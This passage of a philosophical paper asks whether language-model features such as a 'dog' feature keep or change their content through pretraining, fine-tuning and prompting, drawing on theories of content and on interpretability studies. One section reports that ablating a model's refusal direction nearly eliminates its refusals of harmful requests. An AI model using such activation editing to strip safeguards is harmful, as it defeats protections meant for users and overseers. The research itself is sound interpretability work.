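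For Godfrey-Smith, successes after release could not affect what D means, because once the weights are frozen, new successes don't help to explain why D is there. They are benefits, which he distinguishes from functions. His example is fruit flies that grow larger in cooler places because of how their metabolism works. Larger flies are less likely to dry out, so this helps a population in the Middle East, where the cool places are also the dry ones, and harms flies around Puerto Rico, where the dry places are hot. He denies that adjusting the fly's size to the humidity is a function even in the Middle Eastern population, because the effect is an inevitable result of the fly's physiology. Schwartz's account would allow use after release to maintain an existing function, but not to create a new one, since that still requires selection.

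This view also handles the two identical copies of a model, one frozen for release and the other still in training, better than the view that learning has a fixed end. When the same description of a fox sets off D in both copies, D has the same past in each, so the firing is an error in both or in neither. Training on the description may then change D's content in the unfrozen copy, but only for later firings. Freezing the weights a second earlier therefore can't turn part of D's learning into an error.

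### More than one function at a time

After the charity's fine-tuning, D has successes with both dogs and foxes in its record. One way to handle this is to let old successes fade, which makes content a matter of degree. For example, the weight of each success could halve every time H further successes occurred. If D has a long record with dogs followed by n successes with foxes, then

fox share = 1 − 2^(−n/H)

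With n = 10,000, the fox share is 94% if H is 2,500, 50% if H is 10,000, and about 7% if H is 100,000. No single report changes D from representing dogs to representing foxes. This fits Artiga's example of the man with the caiman, whose concept seemed to shift gradually towards crocodiles.

But choosing H is just as hard as choosing how long "recent" lasts. It is also unclear what a share of content is, or what it would mean for D to be 75% wrong if it is 75% about foxes and a dog activates it. A defender could treat the shares as measuring how much each animal explains D's persistence, and accept that while both shares are large, there is no definite answer to whether a firing is an error. That seems tolerable during a short transition, but a model that developers often retrain might be in transition much of the time. The rule also needs a reason to assign D the content "dog" or the content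 "fox" rather than "dog or fox", which has a share of 100% throughout.

The layered version of the view keeps the functions separate. Garson holds that a connection that wins a competition gains a function in addition to any it had before. D could therefore have one function from pretraining, involving dogs and the words that tend to follow them, and another from the charity, involving foxes and the box. This fits Williams's claim that different kinds of training give a model different tasks.

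A feather can have two functions, such as keeping a bird warm and helping it fly. Two contents are more of a problem for a representation, because content determines when it is correct. If D has two contents, dog and fox, and a dog sets it off, then D is correct as a representation of dogs and mistaken as a representation of foxes, so there may seem to be no single answer to whether there has been an error.

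The model's output can usually be judged right or wrong whatever D means. If the model ticks the fox box in response to a report about a dog, the tick is wrong, because the charity decided what a tick stands for. Which of the two contents D has affects only whether we attribute the error to D or to the later processing that relied on it. For D itself, the best reply is to look at what it is doing on the occasion, and at the history that gave it that effect. Dogs explain why D raises the probability of "leash", and foxes explain why the charity's fine-tuning made it lead to a tick. If a dog causes D to do both at once, D is correct in the first role and mistaken in the second, which is no contradiction.

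The reply works only if the two phases gave D different effects. Suppose D raised the probability of "fur" in both phases, first because this helped with dogs and later because it helped with foxes. We then can't tell from D's effects which history applies, and the natural conclusion is that its content has widened to dog-or-fox. Even where the effects differ, we have to look at D's present role in the network to decide which part of its past matters. It is then reasonable to ask whether that role alone could fix D's content.

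## The view that no training phase fixes content

Suppose two features have different histories but now respond to the same passages and have the same effects on later layers. If present role alone fixes content, they mean the same thing, and there is no need to decide when the learning period ended for either. Fodor's own theory is of this kind. Other philosophers do without a learning period in other ways. Some appeal to the public language a model learns from, and others deny that anything singles out one content for the dog feature D.

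### Foxes that depend on dogs

Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory starts from the idea that mistakes depend on getting things right. Foxes set off D only because they look like dogs and dogs set off D. If dogs stopped setting off D, foxes would stop too. But if the animal learned to recognise foxes, foxes would stop setting off D and dogs would still do so. The link between foxes and D therefore depends on the link between dogs and D, but not the reverse, which is why D is about dogs.

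The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the theory into three conditions. D means dog if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause D;
2. anything else that causes D does so only because dogs do, and dogs don't cause D because of those other things;
3. this dependence holds at a single moment, and isn't just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition concerns only what would happen to the other links if we broke the dog link now, not how any of the links were learned. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell only because food already made them salivate, but salivation doesn't mean food. Someone might also learn to apply D to dogs entirely by watching foxes, and that shouldn't make D mean fox. Because history doesn't matter to Fodor's condition, applying D to a fox can be a mistake at any time, including just before training ends.

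Nobody can easily break such a link in a person, but researchers could try it on a frozen model. Suppose the early layers combine details such as pricked ears and a trotting gait into an intermediate feature, L, which responds to doglike descriptions and turns on D. Vague descriptions of foxes activate L too. The researchers could cut the connection from L to D, or they could alter the early layers so that descriptions of one animal no longer activate L. The results might look like this:

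| Change to the model | D fires on clear descriptions of dogs | D fires on vague descriptions of foxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 40% |
| Cut the connection from L to D | 3% | 2% |
| Stop foxes from activating L | 95% | 2% |
| Stop dogs from activating L | 3% | 40% |

The results look like the asymmetry Fodor needs when the researchers break the dog link by cutting the connection from L to D. Foxes then lose their effect along with dogs, while dogs keep their effect when the researchers stop foxes from activating L. But when they stop dogs from activating L, foxes keep their effect, so on that test the fox link doesn't depend on the dog link.

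In *Covariance II*, Cummins makes this objection about mice and shrews. To get Fodor's result, we have to break the mouse link after the stage at which both animals look mousey, and the shrew link before it. Each link depends on the other if we break both after that stage, and neither does if we break both before it. Cummins admits that a defender could specify where to break each link, but he thinks this would at best give a formula that matches the right contents without explaining why a state has them.

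A defender might prefer a single rule: break each link with the smallest change that would do it. In a model, we could measure this as the size of the change to the weights. Dogs probably activate L through many details, such as barking, leads and the names of breeds, while vaguely described foxes activate it through only a few. The smallest change that stops all the dogs would probably be to cut the connection from L to D, since the routes have already met at L, and this would stop the foxes too. Stopping only the foxes would take a smaller change, to the few routes that lead from foxes to L. This gives Fodor his asymmetry without assuming anything about what D means.

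The size of a change depends partly on how the network stores its calculation. In some parts of a transformer, we can multiply one set of weights by ten and divide the next set by ten without affecting any output. Breaking a given link may then require a much larger or smaller change, so under this rule two models that always behave identically could have dog features with different contents. The rule also fails if the model can't distinguish the animals. Cummins imagines that learning about shrews just makes people unsure about mice as well, so whatever breaks one link breaks the other.

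Other objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can also be applied to models. For example, electrodes in the brain could produce D whether or not dogs ever did, which violates the second condition. Researchers do something similar when they add a feature's direction to a model's activations. A defender of Fodor could reply that the only causes that count are those that come through the model's input.

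But dogs affect the model's input only through text. They couldn't activate D unless passages about them did, while those passages would still activate D when supplied as input even if people stopped writing about dogs. By Fodor's test, D's link with dogs depends on its link with the text, so D seems to be about passages. Yet there are many such passages, and breaking D's link with one leaves the rest intact. So perhaps none of these links is basic, and D may have no content at all.

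Rupert has proposed a simpler rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Best Test Theory. It covers only natural kinds, such as species, and says that a mental term refers to the kind that most reliably triggers it over an individual's life. Suppose the model has processed a million passages about dogs and 500,000 about foxes. In the invented case, D fired on 950,000 of the dog passages and 50,000 of the fox passages, or 95% and 10%. By this rule, D means dog, and firing on a fox is a mistake no matter when it happens.

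This uses the model's past, but it doesn't divide that past into learning and later use. However, rates can favour odd candidates. If the model had met only three passages about jackals, and D fired on all three, D would represent jackals rather than dogs. Similarly, a child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, in which case the theory seems to imply that her pig-concept is about the question.

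### A copy with no past

Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a human being, is the usual test case for whether a theory of content can leave out history. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, describes the intuition that Swampman's states must be about things, since he would laugh if tickled and speak as we do. Lalor suspects that this intuition is strong partly because the case is so unlikely. Things that walk and quack like ducks are nearly always ducks, so we have little practice with exceptions.

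The language-model equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. For a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. The accidental model would produce the same text about dogs as the trained one, including the errors. Historical theories imply that its D means nothing, at least at first, while Fodor's theory implies that it means whatever D means in the trained model. An ordinary copy of a trained model differs from Swampman because it has D as a result of the original's training, which a historical theory can count as part of the copy's past.

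Lalor uses a heart attack to illustrate a good argument for historical theories. A man's artery clots, and at that moment an exact duplicate of him appears. The man's heart is failing to pump blood, which is what natural selection favoured hearts for doing. The duplicate's organ has no such history, so pumping blood isn't its function and it isn't malfunctioning. Similarly, D in the accidental model fires on dogs and on some foxes, and a list of its firings doesn't identify any of them as errors. Fodor would say that asymmetric dependence identifies the firings on foxes as errors, but we have seen that whether it does depends on where we break the links.

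Lalor accepts that content needs a causal history but thinks a very short one may be enough. Suppose Swampman appears with his hand raised to wave away a fly. He keeps waving only if there is a fly, and his eyes follow it. Lalor argues that the states controlling his hand are by then about the fly. If Swampman instead flashed between planets with different flylike insects, too quickly to finish looking at any of them, his states would not be about any of them.

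It is unclear whether this helps the accidental model. A user's description of a dog may keep D active while the model writes a reply, as the fly keeps Swampman's hand moving. But if the weights are frozen, nothing that dogs do explains why D remains in the network. At best, Lalor's proposal might give content to the activations in that conversation.

Ignoring history has practical advantages in more realistic cases. Developers sometimes average the weights of two separately fine-tuned models. Without any further training, the merged model may contain a feature that responds to a mixture of animals that no feature in either original responded to. Defenders of a historical theory have to decide which training history determines that feature's content. Someone who relies on present relations can just test the feature, and can do the same for any model whose developer hasn't published the training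 data.

### Borrowing meaning from a language

Another account that needs no learning period starts with words. English speakers gave "dog" its meaning before anyone built a language model, so a model that uses the word may not need to give it a meaning of its own.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that we should judge a model's output by theories of linguistic meaning rather than theories of mental content, such as Dretske's. Theories of linguistic meaning describe what it takes to be an ordinary user of words, and we ask whether a model's output means anything because the model is skilled with words.

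Grindrod also thinks that language models fare poorly under theories of mental content. A model could learn to predict text in an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so success at prediction doesn't seem to give it any function involving the world. It would also be odd if fine-tuning gave it such a function, because pretrained models already wrote impressive text without fine-tuning, which Grindrod considers a relatively marginal procedure.

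Neither argument is decisive. Dogs are part of the history of an English model's training text, but not of the artificial language's text, and they may help to explain why some of the English model's features reduce the loss. Fine-tuning is no longer always a small part of training, and even a small amount could affect content.

The positive part of the argument doesn't depend on these points. The philosopher of language Gareth Evans distinguished between the producers and consumers of a naming practice, which is roughly the body of information a community associates with a name. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can add to the information. Consumers rely on what others have passed on but still refer to the named thing, as everyone alive today does with Aristotle. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. Even without fine-tuning, models can often classify "Barbara"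 as the name of a person and "NHS" as the name of an organisation in a sentence about Barbara moving to the UK to work in the NHS.

Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod considers a version without that requirement, but then something else has to determine which person a shared name refers to. One suggestion is that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can do this.

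Ruth Millikan's theory relies even less on what is in a speaker's mind. She holds that words survive because using them benefits both speakers and hearers, and that each use copies earlier ones. An ant that happens to trace "dog" in the sand hasn't used the word, because the word's past usefulness plays no part in explaining the shape. Grindrod argues that a word's past usefulness does help to explain a language model's output, since pretraining makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word. A program that chooses each word from the previous one alone captures these factors much too crudely.

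If this is right, the boundary objection is much weaker for words. An early checkpoint that prints "dog" at random is like the ant, and a finished model isn't. There may be no exact step at which the model begins to use the word, but that doesn't matter because the word means the same throughout training. If a finished model calls a fox a dog, its answer is false in English, even if the model keeps learning.

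#### From words to features

Grindrod's argument doesn't yet establish what D means, because D isn't a word and nobody uses it to communicate. This is more a limit of scope than a flaw, since the argument is about output.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a similar idea to internal representations. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they have heard of it from others. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, a language model is a further link in this chain of testimony and so has an indirect causal connection with uranium. But they don't think this connection is enough for content. Their account also requires a history that gives a state the function of carrying information about uranium, so learning still matters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that a representation's direct tie to things in the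 world is what matters, but argues that how a model's vectors get such a tie remains an unsolved problem.

Testimony is more useful against the disjunction problem when a speaker defers to other people. Suppose someone can't tell uranium from thorium and would call either one "uranium". If he calls thorium "uranium", he is wrong, because his confusion doesn't change what the word means in English. His thought may get its content from the word, since he uses the word to express it and would accept correction from a chemist.

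Perhaps D could get its content from the word it most helps the model use. D would then mean dog, and its response to a fox would be a mistake. But D also raises the probability of "leash" and "fur", and people also use "dog" to talk about sausages. Other features may not correspond to any word, if models don't categorize the world as we do.

A correct output also doesn't settle whether a feature represented the input correctly. Suppose a vague description of a fox activates D, but later layers detect a white-tipped tail and the model correctly answers "fox". The model has made no mistake by the standards of English, but whether D misrepresented the fox is still an open question, and theories about the meaning of words weren't designed to answer it.

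### Perhaps no single content is right

Perhaps nothing makes D mean "dog" rather than "dog or fox", so the question has no answer. This would explain why none of the theories provides a fact that settles which of the two D means.

The case for this view is stronger for language models than for brains. We can always suppose that the deciding fact about a person lies in a childhood that nobody recorded, but researchers could in principle have a model's every training passage, its weights at every step and the result of any intervention. They could agree about all of this and still disagree about what D means, depending on whether they favoured pretraining, feedback or present relations as what fixes its meaning. It is hard to see what further discovery about the model would settle the disagreement.

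Daniel Dennett, who thought content depends on interpretation, gave an example in 1987 that applies well to a frozen model. A drinks machine built to accept American quarters is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Its internal state used to signal a quarter, and at some point we start to say it signals the Panamanian coin. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact, beyond the job people have given the machine, about what the state means or when its meaning changes.

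An interpreter can still have reasons to prefer one interpretation. We can say that D means dog and is sometimes wrong, or that it means dog-or-vaguely-described-fox and is never wrong. The first interpretation is simpler and better explains why D leads the model to predict "leash". The second might be more useful to someone investigating which descriptions lead the model to mix up foxes and dogs. On this view, two people who choose different interpretations needn't be disagreeing about a fact.

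Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, replace the yes-or-no question of whether a symbol is grounded with an audit against several standards, though they don't deny that there are facts about meaning. Each result is relative to a context, a type of meaning and a reference distribution, among other things. We could therefore say that D tracks dogs well in veterinary records and badly in reports from a nature reserve, without giving an overall verdict. But one of their standards does depend on history, since a strong claim to grounding requires that the system acquired the relevant mechanisms through learning or evolution.

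However, disagreement among theories doesn't establish indeterminacy, even when everyone has the same evidence, because one theory might explain that evidence better than the others. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest what a good theory should explain, including how content differs from mere correlation, how misrepresentation is possible, and what will happen when we intervene on a state. A theory that did this clearly better than its rivals would be a reason to think D has a definite content.

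Indeterminacy also limits how we can explain a model's errors. If the model writes that a fox is a dog, the sentence is false so long as English words have definite meanings, whatever D means. But we can't say that the model wrote it because it misrepresented the fox, since there may be no fact about whether it did. Nor can we always distinguish misrepresentation from a case where the model represents the animal correctly but writes something else.

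On this view, there can still be some internal errors. Suppose the possible contents of D are "dog", "dog or fox" and "any member of the dog family". If a fox activates D, the firing is an error only if D means "dog", so it isn't definitely an error or definitely correct. But if a paragraph about tax law activates D, the firing is an error on all three contents, so we can call it an error without choosing between them.

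However, we need a way to decide which contents belong on the list of possible ones. "Dog or paragraph about tax law" also fits the firings, and if we allow it, the tax paragraph is no longer a definite error. We could exclude that category as too contrived for any feature to represent. But "dog or fox" is also somewhat contrived, and a rule strict enough to exclude both would leave only "dog" and "any member of the dog family". Whether the fox is a definite error would then depend on whether "any member of the dog family" belongs on the list.

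## Does fine-tuning change what representations stand for?

The pretraining and feedback views imply different effects of fine-tuning. If pretraining fixed what the dog feature D is about, fine-tuning should mostly change how often the model uses D and how much D affects its answers. D should still respond to the same passages and play much the same role. If fine-tuning often changes what features respond to, or gives them new roles, it is harder to maintain that pretraining fixed their content.

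The evidence can weaken the pretraining view more than the feedback view. Someone who thinks feedback determines what representations mean can accept that D looks exactly the same before and after fine-tuning, because on that view feedback can change when an existing feature counts as correct without changing the feature itself.

### How to compare two versions of a model

Researchers can compare the original and fine-tuned models by training a probe on the original's activations and applying it to the fine-tuned model's. If the probe still separates text about dogs from text about foxes, the same directions still carry that information. A probe shows only that information is present. To test whether later layers can use it, researchers copy activations from one model into the other at a chosen layer and word, which they call *patching*, and see how the output changes.

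Both methods require researchers to know what they are looking for. To search more widely, they train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list of directions. They then read the passages on which each entry is strongest to work out what it responds to. A *crosscoder*, the tool that Bayazit and colleagues used on pretraining checkpoints, does this for several models at once. Each feature has one strength on each passage but a separate direction in each model:

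original activation ≈ Σ fⱼaⱼ + constant

fine-tuned activation ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ + constant

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j, and aⱼ and bⱼ are its directions in the original and fine-tuned models. If aⱼ is very short, the feature contributes little to the original model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, compared the lengths with this score:

½ × [1 + (length of bⱼ − length of aⱼ) ÷ the greater length]

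A feature scores 0.5 if its length is the same in both models, and 1 if its length is zero in the original model. If D had length 0.5 in the original model and 2 in the fine-tuned model, its score would be 0.875.

### After supervised fine-tuning

Many researchers have suspected that fine-tuning mostly improves mechanisms a model already has. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this on Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read what was in each of seven boxes, in sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", and then had to say what was in one of them. When the researchers kept 72 of the original model's attention heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the model still got 66% of the answers right, the same as with all its heads working.

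They then tried the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned versions. In a version tuned on conversations with users, these heads alone gave 65% accuracy, against 67% for the full model. In two versions tuned on arithmetic, they gave 73% and 72%, against 82% for the full models. So the original heads did better than before, but they no longer accounted for all of the full models' accuracy. When the researchers searched the arithmetic versions again, they found 175 heads involved, including nearly all of the original ones.

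These counts describe the mechanism, but another result has more to do with content. Prakash and colleagues changed one detail of the text at a time and found that the heads passed along the position of the relevant box in the text, rather than its letter or contents. This was true in both the original model and the fine-tuned ones, which suggests that the activations still carried the same information and that later layers still used it in the same way.

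This is what the pretraining view predicts, but it isn't a hard test. The arithmetic training had nothing to do with boxes, so there was no reason to expect it to give these heads a new standard of success for boxes.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, included facts that did appear in the fine-tuning data. They compared the original Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, and with Meta's finished Instruct model. They gave the models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", copied activations from the true statement into the false one, and recorded where this moved the model towards answering "true". Across seven sets of statements, the resulting map for the supervised version had a correlation of at least 0.979 with the original model's map. They repeated the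 work on Mistral-7B, with similar results.

A fact could stay in the same place while the activations there came to mean something else, so these researchers also patched activations from one model into another. Activations from the original model nearly always worked in the fine-tuned models, but patching in the other direction often failed. The fine-tuned models can evidently still use the old representations, and have also developed some that the original can't use. This doesn't show that the new representations have new contents. Someone who learns French may start writing "chien" instead of "dog" in her notes, and her old friends may be unable to read it even though the meaning is the same.

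The same study also looked for a direction that tracks whether a model treats a statement as true, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Applied to the supervised version's activations, the original model's direction correctly classified 95.6% of statements about the classification of animals, compared with 96.0% for the supervised version's own direction. Adding the original direction to the activations also changed the supervised version's true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding its own.

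This result bears on content more directly than evidence about location does, because it concerns both what activates the direction and what the direction does. If a representation's present role fixes its content, this direction probably kept its content. But the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so we can't tell from this result whether the direction tracks what is true or what people generally say. The two differ for a statement such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", if enough writers make that mistake. If the direction classified many popular errors as true before training on feedback and as false afterward, then what it responds to would have changed in the way the feedback view predicts.

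#### Refusing

The results for refusal are different. Du, Li and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and the original model's direction had little in common with those of the fine-tuned models. Adding the original model's direction to the supervised version still made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Adding it to the finished Instruct model produced refusals only 8% of the time, while adding that model's own direction produced them every time. Removing the Instruct model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the original model's direction only cut them to 95%.

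The original model refused harmful requests only 21% of the time, so pretraining had established much less of a role for this direction than for representations of capitals. That makes it a good candidate for a feature whose content comes from fine-tuning. A defender of the pretraining view could say that the original model already represented requests as harmful, and that fine-tuning merely connected this representation to refusing. To support that, they would need to find the older representation inside the fine-tuned model and show that the new direction depends on it.

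#### Small movements and large differences

How much supervised fine-tuning seems to change also depends on the measurement. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions, on four separate tasks. He compared each activation before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity never fell below 0.96. But when he described the same activations with a sparse autoencoder that Google had trained on the original model, the lists of active features were much less alike. After training on judging whether one sentence follows from another, their similarity in a late layer was 0.557.

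Cosine similarity can stay high while what an activation represents changes, if activations share a large common part. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), where the 10 is present on every input. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.99. Subtracting the common part, as a sparse autoencoder roughly does, leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. If the second number is the dog feature D and the third is a fox feature, the model has gone from treating the animal as a dog to treating it as a fox, even though the full activations are almost identical by cosine similarity.

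But the lower figure may overstate the change. The autoencoder learned its list of features from the original model, so some of the fall could be because the list no longer fits the activations well. The figure is also an average over thousands of features, so to find out whether D had changed what it responds to, we would need to look at how D itself fires on dogs and foxes.

### Features that seem to be new

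If fine-tuning creates features that the original model lacked, pretraining can't have fixed their content. Crosscoders appeared to detect many such features, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that most were artifacts of the method. The paper compared the original Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, which had gone through both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning.

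The standard crosscoder had a penalty on the length of each feature's directions, to keep its descriptions simple. If a feature contributed a little to the original model and a lot to the chat model, the penalty could shrink its direction in the original model to zero, making the feature look new. The crosscoder could also describe one shared feature as two, with one entry for dogs in the original model and another for dogs in the chat model. Minder and colleagues checked how well each supposedly new feature helped explain the original model's activations. Of 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had assigned only to the chat model, most didn't qualify as specific to it.

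A different kind of crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and has no penalty on length, largely avoided these problems. Some of its chat-only features responded to false statements by users or to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded to personal questions, especially those addressed to the model. Its strength was 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?" About 40% of the chat-only features responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

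These features also affect what the model writes. The researchers took the original model's activations, added chat-specific features to them, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the features most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own, while adding the other half closed only 6%.

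A feature for questions about the model itself seems a strong example of new content, since a network trained on ordinary documents would have little use for one, but it might have come from pretraining. Documents include interviews, so pretraining might have produced a feature for personal questions to an interviewee, which chat training then made fire at the end of a user's turn. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs. That distinction matters most for our purposes, and even an old feature that fires differently could have kept its content or changed it.

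Crosscoders can also miss new features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a test on ten models fine-tuned to behave in some narrow way. The improved type of crosscoder found a feature behind the new behaviour in five of the models at one setting and four at another, while a version designed to look for differences found one in all ten. Failing to find new features is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning produced none.

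### After reinforcement fine-tuning

The effects of supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning are hard to compare because the two usually involve different data. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided this problem by training each of two Qwen models both ways on the same mathematical problems. Most features were about equally important before and after either kind of training. But after supervised fine-tuning, the crosscoder assigned many features almost entirely to the fine-tuned model and many others almost entirely to the original. There were few of either kind after reinforcement fine-tuning.

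The models also behaved differently. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday matters, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before fine-tuning, 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1% after reinforcement fine-tuning. The supervised version may have lost features it needed, or kept them but stopped using them properly.

Shi and colleagues used the crosscoder with a penalty on length. Supervised fine-tuning probably changed the strength of more features, so the penalty could have made more old features look new. I wouldn't rely on their account of which features are new, but their finding that reinforcement fine-tuning disturbs the model less is plausible, and other methods support it.

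They also picked out a small set of features that were more active in the reinforcement-tuned model on questions that only that model had answered correctly. Strengthening 16 of these features in the original Qwen2.5-7B enabled it to answer 56% of such questions in a science set. This suggests that the original model already had most of what it needed to answer them but wasn't using it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes a similar explanation for models trained to reason at length. They may have already been able to check a result or go back a step, and learned when to do so.

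#### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement fine-tuning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged in the published models they examined. They count methods such as direct preference optimisation as reinforcement fine-tuning. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

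The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the network. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and allowed only those weights to change, they got almost the same models. The other weights seem to have played little part in the training, though they still help the network process text.

Some of these weights may look unchanged only because of rounding. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a format with few digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.5 therefore stays at 0.5 unless training moves it by about 0.002, and reinforcement learning usually takes smaller steps. The same paper cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training in a more precise format changes nearly all the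 weights.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding exaggerates the pattern but doesn't cause it, because reinforcement learning makes only very small changes to some weights whatever the number format. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning continues, so these percentages may not apply when developers use it on the scale of pretraining.

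Even an exact count of the changed weights would be very little evidence about content. If D already responds to both dogs and foxes, changing a few weights could give it a new function by connecting it to a different answer. But changing a billion weights by tiny amounts could leave everything D does unchanged.

#### Which features change

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps, saved 13 checkpoints, and described all of them with a single sparse autoencoder. This kept each feature's direction fixed, so they could track changes in its average strength. Only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, while features for the objects and units in a problem tended to weaken.

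The reward helps explain this. The model scored only if its answer was right and inside a particular marker. The share of responses that met both conditions rose from 5% to 17.5%, but the share with the right answer in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. When the researchers added the strengthened features' directions to the original model's activations, 19.2% of its responses met both conditions. Most of what this short run achieved was therefore available in the original model's features.

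Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, with the share of right answers in any format reaching about 41%, up from 30%. A group of features involved in arithmetic stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the original. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Strengthening them in the original model produced only a small part of the improvement.

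That is close to the pretraining view's prediction that old features will be used at better times. But the method makes some other changes hard to see. If D's direction had rotated, the change would have appeared in the fixed list as one feature weakening and another strengthening. The autoencoder also did not explain about half of the variation in the activations, which could include new features or changes to old ones. And since the training was on mathematics, it gives us no reason to expect a change in features for animals.

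### When the measurements and the content come apart

Comparing mechanisms can be misleading, as two hypothetical models show. In the first, an engineer renumbers the positions in the activations and rearranges the weights to match, so the model's outputs stay the same. In the second, from the earlier nature-reserve case, fine-tuning connects D to a flag for the whole dog family without changing when D fires.

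| | Renumbered model | Nature-reserve model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | Nearly all | 0.1% |
| Similarity of D's direction before and after | About 0 | 1 |
| How often D fires on dogs and foxes | As before | As before |
| What D causes | The same as before | The same as before, plus the flag |

The renumbered model has changed enormously by the first two measures, while the nature-reserve model has hardly changed. But renumbering only moves D in activation space. It doesn't affect what D is about, because D has the same causes, effects and training history as before. A sparse autoencoder built for the original model would wrongly suggest that D had vanished. A crosscoder would do better because it allows D to have a different direction in each model.

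In the nature-reserve model, D fires on the same passages and in the same direction after fine-tuning as before, so a crosscoder would find a shared feature and a probe would work just as well. But fine-tuning has given D a new function, which it performs successfully when it fires on a fox. On the feedback view, D may now represent any member of the dog family, at least when it controls the flag. If so, firing on a fox, which was an error before fine-tuning, is now correct. Researchers comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would miss this change unless they also tested what D causes.

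Comparing two models' internals would sometimes not be enough to tell whether their representations stand for the same things. Suppose developers give two copies of a model otherwise identical training to name the animal in a report, but one team rewards answers that match photographs and the other rewards whatever most readers would say. If readers correctly recognise the animal in every training report, both teams give every answer the same score. The two copies end up with identical weights, so no probe, patch or crosscoder could find a difference. On the feedback view, they could still have different standards of success, because the teams would have scored answers differently if readers had made mistakes.

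If a representation's present role fixes its content, the two copies mean the same thing, and the patching and truth-direction experiments are highly relevant. Historical theories also require a record of why a feature kept its influence. None of the studies above provides one for individual features, and Williams's intervention test can't either, because it assumes a standard of success from the start.

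Researchers could collect part of this record during fine-tuning by switching D off on each training example where it fired and measuring how the model's score changed. Suppose this lowered the average score on reports about dogs from 0.9 to 0.6 and raised it on reports about foxes from 0.5 to 0.7. Training would then have kept D's new connection because D helped with dogs, even if D also fired on many foxes. If switching D off lowered the score on both, as we would expect for the nature reserve's flag, foxes would be part of the reason training kept the connection.

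They could do the same for pretraining, using the loss in place of the score. I expect the two records would agree for most features of the kind Du, Li and colleagues tested, such as those involved in recognising true statements about cities and animals. For the feature that controls the nature reserve's flag, the pretraining record could point to dogs alone while the fine-tuning record pointed to dogs and foxes. Both records would be accurate, and we would still need a reason to use one rather than the other to determine what D means.

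## Does adapting to a prompt count as learning?

The history of what kept a feature in place ends when a model's weights stop changing, but the model can still pick up a new task from its prompt. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested that a prompt can give a model's states a standard of correctness that its training never did. Their example is a prompt that lists a few colour words, each followed by the three numbers that make a screen show that colour, such as "red" followed by 255, 0, 0, and then gives a new colour word. The right numbers depend on the colour itself, not only on which text is likely to come next, so the prompt seems to give the model a task about the world. The standard disappears with the prompt, which they admit is quite unlike the human case.

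They don't think every prompt sets a standard of accuracy. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a prompt with worked examples to make a language model break down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for the robot. These steps are goals. A factual statement is wrong if it doesn't match the world, but when a goal doesn't match the world yet, the robot is supposed to change the world. So it is doubtful that SayCan's prompt sets a standard of accuracy.

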